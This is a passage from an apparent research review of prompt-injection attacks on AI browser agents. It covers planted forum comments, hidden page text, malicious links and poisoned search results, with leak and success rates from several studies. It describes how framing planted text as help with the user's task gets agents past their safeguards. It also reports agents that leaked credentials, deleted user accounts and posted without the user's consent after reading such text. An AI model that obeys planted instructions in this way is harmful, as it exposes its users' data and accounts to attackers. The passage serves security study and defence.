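Tenable demonstrated two attacks that started from a comment. One was the data theft just described, which required the user to send a second message. The other made SearchGPT add a link to a malicious website at the end of its summary. This attack was simpler because it didn't involve the main model's memories, but the user had to click the link.

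Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, a separate security advisory, describes how instructions planted in a comment could also make ChatGPT save a memory telling it to leak data in every later answer. This would be worse for the victim than a single theft because the memory is stored in their ChatGPT account, so the leak could continue after they closed the conversation. Moderators could prevent new infections by deleting the comment, but they couldn't remove the saved memory.

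Another of Tenable's demonstrations affected users who had only asked ChatGPT a question, without naming a page. The researchers used their own websites on obscure topics, including a humorous one about their team, the LLM Ninjas. Their server showed the planted instructions only to SearchGPT and gave other visitors a harmless page, whereas a commenter can't choose what different visitors see. Even combined with the comment attack, this demonstration doesn't show that a comment can reach anyone who searches for its subject.

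The comment attacks were also easier to stage than they would be on a busy site. The researchers owned the blogs, so no moderator could remove the comments, and they asked ChatGPT to summarise the page containing them. Tenable warns that attackers could post such comments across popular blogs and news sites, but it did not test whether the comments would stay up. Graf and colleagues found that comments usually survive when software extracts a page's text, which makes it more plausible that a comment left up would reach the model, although ChatGPT might handle comments differently from the tool they tested.

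### What OpenAI fixed

Tenable sent OpenAI a full report of the comment attack on December 30, 2024, after a week of messages about where to submit it. Tenable asked for updates six times between January 12 and March 16, 2025, but its advisory records no reply and lists the flaw as unpatched. Tenable had reported the Bing problem on December 10, 2024, and OpenAI had not released a fix for that either, according to its advisory on that problem.

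The clearest record of a fix concerns a different flaw, in which a specially written link could open ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in and submit it automatically when a victim clicked it. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI said on April 30, 2025, that every user had the fix, but Tenable found on May 6 that the problem remained. On July 11 OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic submission and improved the link check.

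The improved link check could also have made comment attacks less harmful, but attackers could apparently still bypass it with Bing links. Tenable shows both comment attacks working this way on ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By November, Tenable had reported working with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities, and said that several still worked on ChatGPT 5. SecurityWeek also reported that OpenAI had patched some of them. Neither account makes clear whether SearchGPT still followed instructions in comments.

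OpenAI later published a paper on its protections against data leaks through URLs. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker can still leak data one letter at a time, using an indexed page for each letter, which OpenAI acknowledges in the paper. This slow leak could therefore remain even if OpenAI closed the Bing loophole. The available evidence doesn't show whether a blog comment can trigger it in the current product.

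### Later disclosures sorted by carrier

Later attacks are evidence about forums only if someone could carry them out by posting on one. Many well-known disclosures don't meet this condition because the researchers controlled the whole page.

In an attack called BioShocking, LayerX, a browser-security company, built a web page with a puzzle based on the video game *BioShock* that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equalling five, until the agent acted as though normal rules didn't apply. The game then sent the agent to an address that redirected to the victim's work repository on GitHub, where the agent copied login details and gave them to the attacker. All six products LayerX tested did this, including Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude's extension for Chrome. The stolen details were harmless text in a file made for the test.

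When the attack became public in June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability and that Anthropic had tried but failed, according to LayerX. Perplexity had closed LayerX's report without acting, and the makers of the other three browsers hadn't responded. LayerX had contacted Anthropic on January 26, 2026, and the other companies in October 2025, so even Anthropic had almost five months to act.

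A Reddit commenter couldn't reproduce BioShocking as LayerX built it, because the page had to react to the agent's answers and redirect the agent to GitHub, which a comment can't do. The user had also asked the agent to play the game, which someone who only wants a thread summarized wouldn't do. A comment might contain a written game or link to a puzzle elsewhere, but LayerX didn't test either approach.

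The later case most similar to the Comet attack used a private message. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how its researchers sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the browser's agent to summarise the last message or the Instagram page, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages. It could send them to the attacker through a web request or, if it could type on the page, through the Instagram chat.

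Trail of Bits writes that the same attack can affect any site that shows other users' content, including Reddit and Hacker News. This is a reasonable inference, but the demonstration used an Instagram direct message, which favours the attacker more than a public comment does. A direct message goes to a chosen person, and nobody else can read it or vote on it first.

Unlike in the Comet attack, all the data stolen in the Instagram case came from the site that carried the instructions. It could also leave through that site's own chat. A browser that stopped its agent from moving data between websites would have blocked the Comet attack at Gmail, but not necessarily the Instagram one. On Reddit, an agent working in a logged-in tab might similarly copy a user's private messages into a public reply.

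Trail of Bits's other tests used GitHub gists (short documents that anyone can publish on GitHub), a PDF and a malicious website. A gist is user-generated content on a respected site, but its author controls the whole document, so it is more like an attacker's own web page than a comment in someone else's thread. Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so readers can't check whether they have fixed the flaws.

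Several other attacks depended on page code that a forum contributor can't write. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib used fully transparent text to make Opera's AI browser leak the email address in a user's Opera account. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a June 2026 disclosure about Mozilla's Tabstack, a service that lets AI agents use the web. Invisible text on a page Brave controlled made the agent go to a form and submit the conversation history through it.

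Permiso's *ChatGPhish* showed that hidden content on a web page could turn ChatGPT's summary into a phishing message. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), the attack exploits people's trust in ChatGPT rather than compromising ChatGPT itself. Tenable had achieved a similar result with a blog comment, so an attacker might be able to use a comment here too instead of their own page.

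The title of a page is another possible route. Insinuator describes a flaw its researchers found in Firefox in October 2025. The browser inserted the title of the open page into the prompt it gave a chatbot, so a malicious page's title could make the chatbot send one of the user's emails to an attacker. Reddit includes a post's title in the title of the web page, which suggests that a poster might have been able to use the same flaw, though a commenter on someone else's post couldn't.

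Other attacks put the instructions in a link. Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* relays LayerX's account of CometJacking, in which a web address contained instructions that directed Comet to the user's connected email and calendar. HashJack put instructions after the "#" sign in an address, a part that browsers don't send to the website. Belshaw's *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon* quotes the security company Cato as explaining that website owners therefore can't see the instructions. An attacker could post either kind of link on a forum, but the agent would get the instructions when someone opened the link, not from reading the thread.

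Attacks through browser extensions and calendar invitations have even less to do with forums. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers an attack that first requires a malicious extension in the victim's browser. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes another extension attack, in which six lines of code forged a user's click and started one of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks. CyberScoop reported a third attack, in which the security company Zenity used a calendar invitation to make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them elsewhere.

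| Carrier | Attacks | Could a forum contributor do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Comet through Reddit; ChatGPT through blog comments | Yes, if the comment stays up |
| Private message | Unnamed browser through Instagram | Probably, on forums with private messages |
| Faint text in an image | Comet's screenshot tool | Possibly, if the forum preserves the image |
| Page title | Firefox's chatbot feature | Possibly, by writing a new post |
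| Attacker-owned page | BioShocking; Opera Neon; Tabstack; frame attack on Atlas | Not in the form demonstrated |
| Link | CometJacking; HashJack; ChatGPT's prefilled prompts | Only by getting someone to open the link |
| Browser extension | BragJack; forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | No |
| Calendar invitation | Zenity's attack on Comet | No |

Li and colleagues' Reddit experiment falls between two rows of the table because the post was on Reddit but most of the instructions were on the researchers' own site. With that partial exception, the Comet and ChatGPT attacks are the only ones here in which researchers used a public post or comment to take over a commercial agent. Later disclosures cover many more products and methods but include few new tests of forums.

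There is some evidence that criminals are using their own websites to try indirect prompt injection for money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. This doesn't prove that an agent paid, and the text was on websites rather than in comments.

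### What a case report can and cannot establish

A working demonstration proves that an attack was possible on the version the researchers tested. It is more informative than separate tests of each step, because an attack can fail even when each step works on its own. In the Comet case, the assistant had to remember the email address while it requested the code, then find the right message in Gmail and return to the right comment on Reddit. A video shows Comet doing all of this in one run.

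Neither Brave nor Tenable reports how many attempts its researchers made or how many failed, so their demonstrations don't show how often the attacks work. The researchers could have rewritten the planted text until it worked, then published only the successful version. A real attacker can prepare the same way on a personal copy of Comet, but the victim may have a different inbox, different logged-in accounts or a newer model. Estimating a success rate takes repeated trials, which other researchers have since run on Comet and ChatGPT Atlas.

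The result also goes out of date quickly. Companies can change the model or its instructions on their own servers, so an attack that worked once may fail later the same day. Announcements of fixes go out of date too. Brave's August 13 test of Comet and OpenAI's April 30 message both suggested that a problem was fixed, but further testing contradicted them. A patch for one demonstration is easier to make and check than a general solution because the company has an example to test against.

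How a company classifies a report is poor evidence of whether the flaw is real. Opera first closed Brave's report on Opera Neon as "Not Applicable", then said it had done so by accident and released a fix within a week of receiving the report. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, but the researchers call their demonstration on Atlas a full proof of concept. Their disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as a complete attack.

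The Comet and ChatGPT reports don't identify any victims either. A real theft through ChatGPT could have left little public evidence. The image requests would have gone to the attacker's server, and the victim might have seen only an ordinary summary of a blog post, with the instructions invisible in the conversation.

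## Experiments on taking over an agent through a forum post

Since early 2025, researchers have run repeated trials to measure how often a forum post can take over an agent. They first used live Reddit posts, and later private copies of forums and imitation pages. In most trials the agent is certain to see the planted text, so their results show how often an agent acts on a post it has read.

### A Reddit post compared with a bare link

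In February 2025, Li and colleagues tested Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. To keep real shoppers from running into the live attack, they invented a product, an "AI-enhanced" German refrigerator, and built a convincing website for it with detailed specifications, a privacy notice and a form for credit card details.

They then posted about the refrigerator on Reddit, partly in a subreddit they had created for it. The posts contained a link to the website and instructions for the agent to complete the user's request there. Because nobody else writes about this refrigerator, a search for it could turn up the posts without the researchers flooding busy forums. For the measured trials, they skipped the search and started the agent at the post. The agent had a card number and an address to protect, as a real shopping agent might.

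The agent gave up the card details in all ten trials that started at the post, but in none of the ten in which the researchers gave it the website's address directly. This gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few trials. Ten successes in ten would be unlikely if the attack's true success rate were below about 70%, and none in ten would be unlikely if it were above about 30%.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to the agent's trust in Reddit, but the post also included an instruction, absent from the bare link, to complete the user's request at the website. That instruction gives an agent a reason to treat the form as the next step of its job. Without it, the agent may see a demand for card details as something its user never asked for.

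To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed two more groups of agents, one that found only the link on Reddit and one that read the instruction on an unknown website. They ran neither, but they did vary the posts. The simplest posts, which had no images and only text directing the agent to the website with little justification, worked best. If the agent was confident because the posts looked like part of a real Reddit community, the more elaborate ones should have worked at least as well. This favours the explanation based on the instruction, but only weakly, because every version was on Reddit and the researchers don't give a success rate for each.

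The same method worked for two other goals. In ten out of ten trials, the agent downloaded and ran a file from a website the researchers had designed to look suspicious. In another ten, it sent an email from the user's account asking the user's parent for money or card details. The researchers also wanted to measure success rates for MultiOn, a commercial agent that ran as a browser extension, but its makers took it offline first.

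These rates are weak evidence about current products, because Computer Use has since moved to newer models. It still matters why the Reddit post worked, and later experiments provide more evidence on that.

### Comments written to fit the user's task

Shapira and colleagues planted comments that looked like help with the user's request, a method they call "task-aligned injection". For example, a comment might claim that the page is out of date and that a better version is available elsewhere. A model can act on this claim to improve its summary without detecting any conflict with the user's wishes.

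The researchers built a travel website called City-Explorer, where visitors could log in and leave comments, and posted their prompt injections as comments. They then gave routine tasks, such as summarising the page, to four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. Do Browser joined the attacker's video meeting with the user's camera and microphone on, reasoning that the meeting would help it write a better summary. Browser Use sent the contents of a system file on the user's computer to the attacker's server. Operator returned a summary about New York City, although the page was about European cities.

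Those were individual demonstrations, but the researchers also measured success rates on Browser Use. They ran it with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 20 trials for each combination of model and attack. Attacks that sent the agent to another website or stopped its work succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials, and attacks that stole a file or posted on social media succeeded in 80 to 100%. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complicated attacks slightly for a different model. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can test attacks on each model beforehand, whereas a forum comment has to work on whichever model reads it.

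It is harder to tell how much the helpful wording contributed, because Shapira and colleagues don't report how often a blunt command would have worked on the same page with the same agents. They do report that Operator was less likely to warn of an attack or ask the user for confirmation when the planted text was phrased as a recommendation. This suggests that its safeguards responded partly to a commanding tone, which an attacker can easily avoid.

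The user's wording also mattered. Operator usually asked for permission before posting anything, but when the user said they were going for coffee and asked it to handle the whole job, it posted an embarrassing comment in the user's name without asking. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator do this without such a request. An attacker can't control what the user asks for, but many people will give agents this kind of freedom to save time.

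### Private data carried from one page to another

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which includes both Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. Its benchmark, SOPBench, measures how often planted text makes an agent carry private data from one website to another. The paper also introduces a defence, SOPGuard.

In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information on one website, such as checking where a recent order is going. The user then moves to a second website and asks for an ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. The second page contains a planted instruction to write the private information on that page. The agent still has the first page in its history, so unlike Comet in Brave's demonstration, it doesn't need to fetch the data.

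The first website is a shop, bank, airline, email service, calendar, messaging service, HR system, document store, health insurer or pharmacy. The second resembles Reddit, X, Discord, GitHub or Google Forms. This makes 50 combinations. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, with invented people and data, so that no real information was at risk.

The position of the planted text depends on the user's request. It may be in the Reddit post the user wants to comment on or in the comment the user wants to reply to, so the agent has to read the planted text to do its job. SOPBench doesn't test whether an agent would notice an unrelated comment further down the thread.

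A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the planted text was meant to extract. If the agent refuses, leaks only part of the data or fails to submit it, the run counts as a success for the user. The published rates may therefore exclude some partial leaks.

Besides Comet and Atlas, the researchers tested BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. They ran each of these three open systems with GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.4, and report 100 runs for every combination of websites, or 45,000 runs for each of two types of attack. They ran the commercial browsers, Comet and Atlas, only three times per combination because a person had to operate them by hand. Comet ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Atlas ran on GPT-5.5, for a total of 600 runs.

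In the first type of attack, the researchers wrote the planted text by hand to suit each page. On GitHub, for example, it looked like advice on handling the issue. In the second type, which they used only on the open systems, a language model repeatedly revised the text.

When the researchers removed the planted text, they saw no leaks from agents that visited the two pages one after the other. The leaks in the main test therefore came from the planted text, rather than from agents simply being careless with what they remembered. In a separate test without an attack, the second page displayed the first inside a frame, and the user asked for a summary of everything on it. Agents leaked in every run of that test, but a forum commenter can't add a frame to a page.

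### Leak rates on Reddit and Google Forms

Wang and colleagues give a separate rate for each combination of websites. The table covers the handwritten attack on eight of the 13 pairings of browser and model, and combines the results for the ten kinds of private data. Each percentage for an open system is the average of ten rates.

| Browser | Model | Reported runs per site | Leaks on Reddit | Leaks on Google Forms |
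|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 30 | 67% | 97% |
| Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 60% | 93% |
| Comet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 67% | 100% |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 20% | 98% |
| BrowserOS | OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 56% | 98% |
| SeeAct | OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 81% | 89% |
| SeeAct | GPT-5.4-mini | 1,000 | 87% | 66% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-5.4-mini | 1,000 | 64% | 73% |

Atlas leaked in 20 of 30 runs on Reddit, 19 each on X and Discord, 12 on GitHub and 29 on Google Forms. These rates are imprecise because each site had only 30 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for Reddit is about 49% to 81%. The difference between Reddit and GitHub could well be due to chance, but the difference between Reddit and Google Forms probably isn't.

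The rates for the open systems should be much more precise, but some of those for VisualWebArena with GPT-5.4 probably come from only about 30 runs each. All 30 of its published rates for X, Discord and GitHub equal a whole number divided by 30, after rounding, which would be extremely unlikely with 100 runs per combination. The BrowserOS rates don't show this pattern.

A browser's software can matter as much as its model. When both systems used GPT-5.4, SeeAct leaked pharmacy data on Reddit in 95% of runs and BrowserOS in 5%, so the model's training can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have better safety measures, and mention that BrowserOS warns its model about prompt injection. The warning might explain part of the difference, but if so, it did little on Google Forms, where BrowserOS leaked data in 98% of runs.

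### Page ownership and the purpose of a form

The higher leak rates on Google Forms might come from the attacker's control over the page, since the attacker writes the whole form but only one post or comment on Reddit. The purpose of a form might also explain them. A form exists to collect names, addresses and similar details, and the user has just asked the agent to fill it in, so a request for a delivery address would look normal there but strange in a Reddit thread.

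SOPBench can't fully separate these explanations, because Google Forms is both its clearest case of an attacker-owned page and the only form it tests. SOPBench's GitHub results count against ownership as the main cause. Like a Reddit commenter, the attacker on GitHub controls only an issue or a comment, yet BrowserOS leaked there in 91% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini and 94% with o3. People often write issues to say what needs doing, so an agent may expect instructions there. However, Atlas leaked less on GitHub than on any other site, so this explanation can't hold for every browser.

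The agents didn't leak when the forms had no planted text, so a form's blank fields aren't enough to cause a leak either. The fields may make the planted request look like part of the user's task, in the same way as the instruction in the refrigerator experiment. The exact-match rule may also raise the rate for forms, because a field usually takes a single value, while an agent may rephrase that value in a comment.

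SeeAct with GPT-5.4-mini is an exception. It had more leaks on Reddit than on forms, which neither explanation predicts. It may have had trouble filling in forms because it is an older system with a small model, and a mistyped value doesn't count as a leak.

Researchers could test the effect of page ownership directly with an attacker-owned discussion page that has no form, and with a legitimate form that displays a stranger's comment. Until someone does, the results for forms don't reliably show how much safer a user is on a forum than on an attacker's own site.

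### Planted text revised by a language model

For the second type of attack, Wang and colleagues adapted TAP, a method of searching for wording that makes a model break its rules. GPT-5.4 wrote several versions of the planted text, and the browser went through both stages of the task with each one. Another copy of GPT-5.4 scored the results from 1 to 10 and explained why each version had failed or succeeded. The next round started from the best versions.

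This attack raised the average leak rate for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 on Reddit from 20% to about 54%, and the rate for HR data from 3% to 49%. A browser that resists text written by hand may therefore be much weaker against an attacker who can practise. The researchers didn't try the attack on Comet or Atlas because it would have taken too much manual work, so the rates for those browsers may understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

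The revised text wasn't always stronger than the handwritten text. For VisualWebArena with o3, leaks of shopping data on GitHub fell from 100% of runs with the handwritten text to 84% with the revised text. The handwritten text had left no room for improvement in this case.

An attacker who practised this way would post only the finished comment. But the model that revised the text had information about what the user would ask for and which private data to request. Someone posting on Reddit would have to write a comment that works without this information.

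### Differences between SOPBench and a real forum

The handwritten text had a similar advantage because the researchers matched each planted instruction to the private data the user had just looked up. An agent that had checked a delivery address, for example, would then read a request for that address. A real commenter can't know whether the next agent to read the comment has just visited a pharmacy's website or an airline's. The commenter could ask for whatever the agent read last, but such a vague request might work less often, and SOPBench doesn't test one.

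The user in SOPBench also always asks the agent to write something on the second page, so an agent that follows the injection only has to change what it was already going to post. In the Comet disclosure, the user wanted only a summary, and the assistant still posted a reply. SOPBench measures the risk for people who let agents write on forums for them, and the rate might be different for people who only want threads summarised.

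Models may behave differently on imitation pages. The document store in SOPBench is called "CloudDocs Test Portal", and the instructions for creating the Discord pages specified a homepage that explains how to judge the agent's replies. A model that recognises a test, or realises that the data is fictional, has less reason to protect the data. That would make the leak rates too high, but the researchers didn't check whether this happened.

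SOPBench tests the handwritten attack with BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, but its text names X, GitHub and Reddit as the second websites, while its results table lists X, GitHub and Google Forms. The table is probably right. In the disputed row, the leak rates with GPT-5.4 are 97 to 98%. On the imitation pages, the same kinds of data leaked in every run on Google Forms but in only 7 to 28% of runs on Reddit. If the row does describe Google Forms, SOPBench has no results for real Reddit pages.

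When BrowserOS ran on GPT-5.4-mini, its results on real X and GitHub pages were close to those on imitation pages. On X, for instance, it leaked email data in 58% of runs on real pages and 61% on imitation ones. With GPT-5.4, those rates were 58% and 27%. A browser can therefore look much safer on imitation pages than on real ones, and BrowserOS's low leak rate on the imitation Reddit pages might not hold on Reddit itself.

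### Replies and new posts on a copied forum

The planted text in SOPBench is always somewhere the agent has to look. *MUZZLE* describes an automated attack system that has to find such a place itself. The system monitors an agent during an ordinary task and ranks the parts of each page the agent reads. It then plants text in the most promising part and runs the agent again. If the attack fails, the system uses the result to choose a different place or different wording.

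One of the test sites was a private copy of Postmill, a forum program similar to Reddit, where the user asked the agent to browse posts and reply. Replies to existing posts were the best carrier. New posts mostly failed because other posts soon pushed them down the feed, where the agent never saw them. Replies also worked best on a copy of a marketplace, and comments on existing issues worked best on a copy of a code-hosting site. These experiments support the idea that an attacker does better to join a discussion that agents already read than to start one.

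The most successful attack on the forum stole the user's password. GPT-4o, the model behind the agent, did not readily comply when the planted text contained a direct request for login details. The system therefore presented the request as a verification step needed to finish the user's task, and sent the agent to a fake login page. The agent entered the username and password in four of five runs. It posted a scam link in two of five and deleted the user's account in one.

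Like the refrigerator attack, this one used a short forum message to send the agent to a page the attacker owned. It also depended on making a harmful step look like part of the user's request. The two experiments used different agents and models, and the copied forum didn't have Reddit's name or reputation. This makes it more likely that the framing matters and that trust in Reddit isn't the only reason these attacks work.

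The four-out-of-five figure measures how often an attacker succeeded after repeated attempts, not how often a single comment worked. In each run, the system could revise its text and try other places until it succeeded or ran out of options. The figure is also very imprecise because there were only five runs for each goal.

The choice of model affected whether an agent followed the planted instructions to the end. GPT-4o often began to follow them and then returned to the user's task, especially before an action it couldn't undo. GPT-4.1 usually continued, and deleted the account in four of five runs. A model's tendency to reconsider may therefore protect users even after an attack has begun to work.

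Some attacks in *MUZZLE* crossed from one site to another. In one of five runs, text planted on the code-hosting site made the agent log in to the forum and delete the user's account there. The user's request had nothing to do with the forum, but the agent had stored login details for it. In another test, a reply on the marketplace led the agent to delete a table from a company's order database in two of five runs.

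### Different sites and different ways of counting

Another group repeated the *WASP* tests, in which agents visit planted posts on private copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents without special protection fell for 36.1 to 61.1% of the 36 Reddit attacks, depending on the model, and 14.6 to 29.2% of the 48 GitLab attacks. In the original tests, agents completed the attacker's goal at most 17% of the time. If both groups counted success in the same way, the increase fits the original researchers' view that their agents failed to complete attacks mainly because they lacked the skill.

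Reddit was the more dangerous site in the *WASP* tests and for Atlas in SOPBench, but BrowserOS leaked far more on GitHub. These differences may have little to do with the sites themselves. The *WASP* tests use nine attack goals on Reddit and 12 different ones on GitLab, so the Reddit goals may be easier. The SOPBench attacks target the same kinds of data on every site, so its comparison is fairer, but its results still depend heavily on the browser. There is no good basis yet for calling any of these platforms safer than another for agents in general.

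Attackers can also plant text in product reviews. In a case study in *AgentVigil* (2025), the user asked an agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who mentioned fingerprint resistance. The agent had to search a copy of an online shop and read the reviews, which took more than ten steps. One review, posted from a regular customer account, contained text that could send the agent to any web address the attacker chose. The study gives no success rate for this scenario, but the request is realistic because it requires the agent to read text written by strangers.

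Success rates also depend on how researchers count repeated attempts. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), which includes Reddit among its three test platforms, runs each attack three times. Its main results count an attack as successful if it works at least once. If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is:

Pr(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)³

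*RedTeamCUA* counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in three attempts, so an attack that works 20% of the time would score about 49%. The paper also gives results for attacks that worked at least twice and all three times. The single-attempt rate is more useful to a user who wants to know the risk of opening one thread, but an attacker whose comment will reach several agents may need only one success.

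## Experiments on slanting an agent's report with one comment

A comment that only recommends something contains no instruction that the agent could refuse, so researchers measure its effect by checking whether the recommendation appears in the agent's report. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech ran the most detailed test, using an attack they call Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

### The attack in three steps

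The attacker chooses a topic, such as Mexican restaurants near Austin, and searches the web using many versions of a question about it. The attacker then picks one of the forum threads that come up repeatedly. This takes no knowledge of the agent's model or instructions, or of the exact question a user will ask.

Next, the attacker writes a short passage that fits the whole topic. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote 80 to 120 words praising an invented business, then rewrote the passage to mention the subjects of many related questions. It also shortened the passage to about 13 words for agents that see only search snippets. The invented restaurant near Austin was called Sol Azteca.

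Finally, the attacker posts the passage as a comment in the thread. For Sol Azteca, the thread was in r/austinfood, a subreddit about eating in Austin.

Since a real attacker can't foresee every question, Zhang and colleagues gave the rewriting model only 80% of the questions on each topic. But the paper's appendix describes a first draft based on all the questions, and the published results don't separate the questions given to the model from the rest. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a passage performs on questions that weren't used to write it.

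### Altering search results on their way to the agent

The researchers simulated the last step instead of posting the passage on Reddit. They built GeoStorm, a program that sits between the search service and the agent. When a search returned the chosen thread, GeoStorm added the passage to the end of the thread's text before the agent received it. Otherwise, the agent got ordinary results. The agents were STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, the three open systems whose retrieval records appear above, and they worked from the same 176 questions.

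This leaves retrieval to the search engine, which is more realistic than handing the agent a poisoned page. But the simulation still makes parts of the attack easier than they would be on a live forum. It assumes that moderators leave the comment up and, in the main test, that the search engine chooses it for the snippet. The researchers also used the system's own logs to find the page it had retrieved most often for each topic, which an attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches.

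Zhang and colleagues count exposure (the agent receives the planted passage), mention (the report contains the invented name), and citation (the report cites an altered page).

The attacker's main goal is for the report to mention the invented business. A report can cite the thread for a real user's comment without mentioning that business, so citation alone doesn't prove that the passage had any influence. Mention is also an imperfect measure, because a warning against Sol Azteca would count. But in all the examples the researchers published, the agent treats the invented name favourably.

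In one run, OmniThink received the full r/austinfood thread with about 100 planted words at the end. Its normal report had led with three real restaurants, Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo. The new report's introduction presented Sol Azteca as a notable destination that locals praised. It supported claims about Sol Azteca's recipes and tacos by citing the websites of Suerte and Matt's El Rancho, neither of which mentioned it.

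### One page, three pages and a whole subreddit

With one altered page per topic, multiplying exposure by mention given exposure gave 30.7% for Co-STORM, as shown earlier. The same calculation for the other two systems is:

STORM: 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.370

OmniThink: 0.574 × 0.378 = 0.217

The published rates are 37.1% and 21.7%, and the small difference for STORM comes from rounding. The researchers also altered the three most frequently retrieved pages on each topic, and then every page a search returned from the most promising subreddit.

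| System | Altered pages | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Co-STORM | Subreddit | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| STORM | Subreddit | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
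| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink | Subreddit | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a review of the field, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that 38 to 51% of reports cited the altered page. In the Cornell paper, however, that range is the mention rate given exposure with one altered page. Across all reports, the citation rate was 34 to 61% and the mention rate was 22 to 37%. The mention rate across all reports is the best measure of how often the attack works from start to finish, provided that the comment stays up and appears in the snippet.

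Altering three pages instead of one raised the mention rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. Covering a whole subreddit helped only with STORM. OmniThink named the invented business less often than it did with one altered page, although its exposure rose to 86.4%, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. On a live forum, covering a subreddit would mean posting in many threads at once, which moderators would be much more likely to notice.

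### How each system selects text

In Co-STORM, several AI agents converse and add every snippet they retrieve to shared notes. The system cited the altered page in every run exposed to it. The final report draws on up to 4,000 words of these notes, and with one altered page, the model left out the invented name about half the time.

STORM researches each question from three perspectives, with three rounds of questions for each. It may use the planted passage when researching from one perspective but not from another, which would explain why it cited the altered page in only 73 to 81% of exposed runs.

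OmniThink filters more strictly, giving the model only the three pieces of text most similar to each section of its report. A planted passage that doesn't closely match any section never reaches the model.

Zhang and colleagues call Co-STORM the most susceptible of the three because it has the highest rates once exposed. But STORM named the invented business in more reports overall, because it runs more searches and was more likely to retrieve the altered page. The overall rate is the better guide to a user's risk. The explanations for each system fit the results, but the researchers didn't test them, for example by adding OmniThink's filter to Co-STORM.

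### Full threads

One comment makes up much less of a full thread than of a snippet. In the full-thread test, Zhang and colleagues added a passage of about 130 words to the end of three pages per topic. In a typical exposed run, the passage made up 0.6% of the text retrieved by Co-STORM, 0.5% of that retrieved by STORM and 3.9% of that retrieved by OmniThink.

When the passage reached the agent, Co-STORM still named the invented business in 52.5% of runs, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. The full-thread test altered three pages, so the fairer comparison is with three altered snippets, and these rates are 9 to 12 points lower than the rates for those. Zhang and colleagues describe the decline as modest, but they compare the results with those for one altered snippet. The overall mention rates fell further, to 18.8% for Co-STORM, 30.7% for STORM and 18.3% for OmniThink, because the passage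 also reached the agents less often.

A longer thread therefore weakens the attack, but an agent doesn't weigh a claim in proportion to its share of the text. A typical thread contains dozens of opinions, and only a few may answer the user's question. A passage written to answer that question competes with few others, even when it makes up less than 1% of the words.

OmniThink cited the altered pages more often with full threads (75.7% of exposed runs) than with three snippets (66.7%), but it named the invented business less often. A full thread contains many real comments worth citing, so a citation is even weaker evidence that the planted passage worked.

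### From 8 words to 131

The researchers tested the effect of passage length on one topic, cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service. They had invented a company that helps customers do this. They wrote six shorter versions of a passage of about 131 words, keeping the company's name and the main claim in each. The table shows how often exposed agents named the company.

| Median words | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
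|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 43% | 25% |
| 13 | 72% | 67% | 50% |
| 18 | 79% | 80% | 38% |
| 21 | 100% | 89% | 50% |
| 26 | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| 35 | 95% | 91% | 38% |
| 131 | 100% | 76% | 50% |

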